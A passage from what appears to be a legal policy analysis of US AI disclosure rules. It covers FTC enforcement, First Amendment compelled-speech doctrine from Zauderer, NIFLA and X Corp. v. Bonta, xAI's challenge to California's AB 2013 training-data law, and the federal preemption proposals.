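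The Supreme Court upheld the order by five votes to two. Justice Frank Murphy thought agencies should make rules for the future where they can, but he left the choice between rules and case-by-case decisions mainly to them. An agency may face a problem it could not have foreseen, know too little to commit to a firm rule, or find that the problem varies too much for any rule to fit. Harlan and Clark later gave similar reasons for judging confessions one at a time. Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting with Justice Felix Frankfurter, objected that the SEC was taking away the managers' profit for conduct that no law had prohibited when they bought the shares.

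The Federal Trade Commission has the same choice for AI disclosures. It usually brings cases under its general ban on deception. In 2024, for example, it acted against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer". Such a case binds one company, though others can learn from it.

Writing a rule takes the Commission much longer. Since 1975, Congress has required it to hold hearings at which interested parties may cross-examine witnesses on disputed facts. Since 1994, it has also needed reason to believe that a deceptive practice is widespread before it proposes a rule. But a company that knowingly breaks a rule can owe a civil penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, while a company that deceives customers in a way no rule covers usually owes no civil penalty for a first offense. A rule is therefore a stronger deterrent, but to write one the Commission must first collect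 some of the evidence that Clark found missing in 1966.

The Federal Trade Commission can gather that evidence without accusing any company of wrongdoing. In September 2025, it ordered seven companies with companion chatbots, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to report how they test for harm to children and what they disclose to users and parents. A state legislature that lacks this evidence could wait for the commission's findings or give a state agency similar powers.

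Case-by-case enforcement is also quicker to reverse than a rule. In 2024, the Commission issued an order against Rytr, an AI writing service that could generate fake customer reviews, but set it aside in December 2025 under new leadership. A company planning a product several years ahead might prefer the stability of a rule, even one it disliked.

### What a government may make a company say

Police officers have no free speech objection to reading the Miranda warnings, because the government is telling its own employees what to say at work. Chatbot companies are private speakers, and the First Amendment protects them against some compelled statements, which limits anyone writing an AI disclosure rule in the United States.

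The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer advertised to women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device. He promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A business has only a minimal interest in withholding "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, so a required disclosure need only be reasonably related to the state's aim of preventing deception, and not be unjustified or unduly burdensome.

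*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) limited this test. California required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice was about the state's services rather than the centers' own and because abortion was a controversial subject.

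A second notice in the same case is closer to AI law. Unlicensed centers had to state in 29 fixed words that they were not licensed medical facilities. They won too, even though the notice was a true fact about their own business, because California had shown only a hypothetical risk that women did not already know it. The notice also had to appear in every advertisement, in as many as 13 languages, so a billboard reading "Choose Life" would have had to carry all of it. Justice Stephen Breyer warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could endanger many ordinary disclosure laws. Thomas, for the majority, replied that he did not question long-accepted health and safety warnings or factual disclosures about commercial products.

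Courts therefore choose among three tests, depending on what the government makes a company say.

| Compelled statement | Test | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial fact about the company's own product or service | *Zauderer* | A reasonable connection to its aim, without undue burden |
| Other commercial speech | *Central Hudson* (1980), or intermediate scrutiny | The law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary |
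| Non-commercial speech, such as political opinion | Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) had to choose among them for a California law on social media. The law required large platforms to report to the attorney general twice a year on whether and how their terms of service defined categories such as hate speech, disinformation and foreign political interference. They also had to report how many posts they had flagged in each category. The trial judge had accepted this as a factual disclosure, since a platform with no policy on hate speech could report that it had none.

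Smith disagreed, writing for three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. He thought the law made a company restate its practices in terms the state chose and so reveal its opinion on disputed questions, such as whether posts about election fraud are misinformation. California argued that the law was only a transparency measure, and he asked, "transparency into what?" He also rejected the idea that a disclosure is commercial whenever customers might care about it. On that reasoning, a state could make a platform disclose its managers' political affiliations.

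The panel applied strict scrutiny and ordered the trial court to block these parts of the law for the time being. Smith suggested that California could have asked platforms for a sample of the posts they removed, with no explanation, but he did not decide whether that would be constitutional. He also left open whether the state could make platforms disclose the text of their terms and how they enforce those terms.

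### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

California's AB 2013 is the first major test of these distinctions for AI developers. Since January 1, 2026, the law has required them to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data that covers twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points, when the developer collected the data, and whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued, arguing that the law compels speech, is too vague to follow, and takes its trade secrets without compensation.

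Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on March 4, 2026. According to the extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he saw nothing political in a customer wanting to know, for example, whether a developer had trained a model on certain medical data. He therefore treated the summaries as commercial speech. He was also inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because, he noted, the Supreme Court had rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertising.

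Under that test, California would eventually have to prove that the summaries help consumers and that a narrower law could not achieve this. Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but had not shown that it probably would. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals".

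Clark's complaint about evidence thus has legal force in these cases. A thin record counts against a company that wants to block a law before trial, because the company has to show that it will probably win, but it counts against the state once the case reaches trial. xAI objects to the pre-trial rule. According to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026), xAI argues in its appeal brief that California had asserted only an interest in "consumer curiosity", which Bernal agreed is not enough, and that he speculated about better reasons the state might prove later.

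Bernal's answer on vagueness bears on the choice between rules and standards. He conceded that "high-level summary" was not "the picture of clarity standing alone", but found that the list of topics made it clear enough. The list is not exhaustive, so a developer cannot be certain it has disclosed everything. Even so, the phrase might have been too vague without the twelve fixed topics.

On appeal, California calls the summaries "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University supports the state. Its brief, as summarized in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), argues for relaxed review of any law that promotes accurate information about commercial products, while xAI wants strict scrutiny.

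The Ninth Circuit heard the appeal on November 18, 2026. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by November 28. The duty remains in force, and Bernal has paused the case in his court. A win for xAI would block enforcement only against that company, and only for now, but the judges' reasoning could matter to every other developer.

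The trade secret claim depends on how much detail California demands. Before Bernal's ruling, Sokhansanj (2026) pointed out in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already published rather general summaries. If the attorney general accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would expose anything valuable. But such general summaries may also give consumers little information, which would make it harder for California to prove that they serve a substantial interest. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok was trained on one of her drawings. A summary might give her a source and a range of dates, but not a searchable list of works.

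### Facts and judgments in AI disclosure law

New York's companion notice looks fairly safe under these cases because "You are not communicating with a human" is a short, factual statement about the company's own product. The main reason for doubt is the unlicensed centers' victory in *NIFLA*. In the experiments on chatbot labels, nearly everyone already knew they were talking to software, so a company could argue that the state is correcting a hypothetical mistake. New York could answer that it wants to interrupt attachment rather than correct a false belief, but nobody has yet shown that the notice interrupts attachment. The state would have a stronger case for a notice on voice agents that callers do mistake for employees.

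A legislature that fixes the words of a notice should also keep to facts that the company would not dispute, such as that the user is talking to a computer program. An earlier New York bill would have made AI companions state that they could not feel human emotion. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could have feelings, so a company could argue that the state was making it take a side, even though most people probably believe the statement.

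The state laws on frontier AI contain both kinds of duty. Under SB 53, a developer must state a new model's release date and languages, which are plain facts. A large developer must also publish a framework describing how it approaches catastrophic risk. A company might compare this second duty to the law in *X Corp.*, because deciding which capabilities are dangerous takes judgment. The state would reply that the framework describes the company's own safety practices, as a factory might describe its fire precautions, and that the company need not take a position on a political controversy. The state has the better argument, but catastrophic AI risk has become a political subject, and a court might give that some weight.

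Incident reports raise a smaller version of the same problem. "Our model entered another company's database on this date" is a statement of fact, but California's form also requires the developer to explain why the incident qualifies as critical, and so to characterize its own conduct. A reporting duty triggered by unauthorized access would avoid most of this problem, because the developer would only have to report what happened.

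These cases give legislators a reason besides predictability and cost to prefer fixed factual items. General bans on deception are also largely safe from First Amendment challenges, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. Duties that require a company to explain its views are the most open to challenge. This complicates the proposal by Schuett and his co-authors that regulators begin with broad principles and learn from how companies interpret them. A regulator could reduce the risk by asking first for facts, such as which tests a developer ran and the results, and by keeping sensitive answers confidential. SB 53 already lets developers redact trade secrets, which Sokhansanj describes as a safety valve against claims like xAI's.

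xAI argues that *Zauderer* should cover only disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or speech that proposes a transaction. Sokhansanj thinks a broad victory for xAI on this argument would call into question SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and common disclosure rules on finance, health and the environment. Simpson, in *xAI v. Bonta*, also sees a possible precedent against transparency laws across the country, and notes that xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI Act in April 2026. Harlan's call for judicial restraint would favor the states here. He objected to judges imposing a disclosure rule that elected officials had not chosen, and judges who strike down a disclosure rule on a broad theory also take the choice away from elected officials.

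### Federal preemption and the pending bills

Congress could also take the choice from the states. Under the Constitution, a valid federal law preempts, or overrides, state laws that conflict with it, and Congress can bar states from regulating a subject at all. A federal disclosure law may set a minimum or a maximum. For example, Congress could require chatbots to identify themselves once, at the start of a conversation. New York could still require its notice every three hours if the federal rule were a minimum, but not if it were a maximum.

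Congress has not overridden the state AI laws so far. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many of them, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so the administration needs a court or Congress to do it.

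*DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Justice Department supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against AI tools that create fake nude images. The law bans a product feature rather than requiring a notice, so a ruling on it may not help a company that objects to a disclosure duty.

According to Transformer, Congress had three major proposals on frontier AI in early December 2026 and had enacted none: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would set a minimum and leave stricter state laws in force. Each would also go well beyond disclosure by establishing a regulator in the Commerce Department and allowing the government to stop dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced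 model. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, where they could see incidents that a developer had failed to report.

Companies have a reasonable case for a single national rule. The twelve companion chatbot laws define these chatbots in several ways, and a small developer may spend more on working out which laws apply than on displaying the notices. But a national rule that states could not exceed would end their experiments before anyone had measured the results. The Supreme Court did something similar in 1966, when Miranda changed the law everywhere at once. Congress could not repeal Miranda, whereas it could repeal its own rule if the rule proved to be a mistake, but the mistake would be harder to detect if no state had tried anything else.

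A new federal regulator would also face the choice in *Chenery* between making general rules and deciding case by case. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, and each model may pose different dangers, so deciding on releases one at a time could make sense. A fixed rule suits incident reports better, because an engineer has to know within hours whether she must file one.
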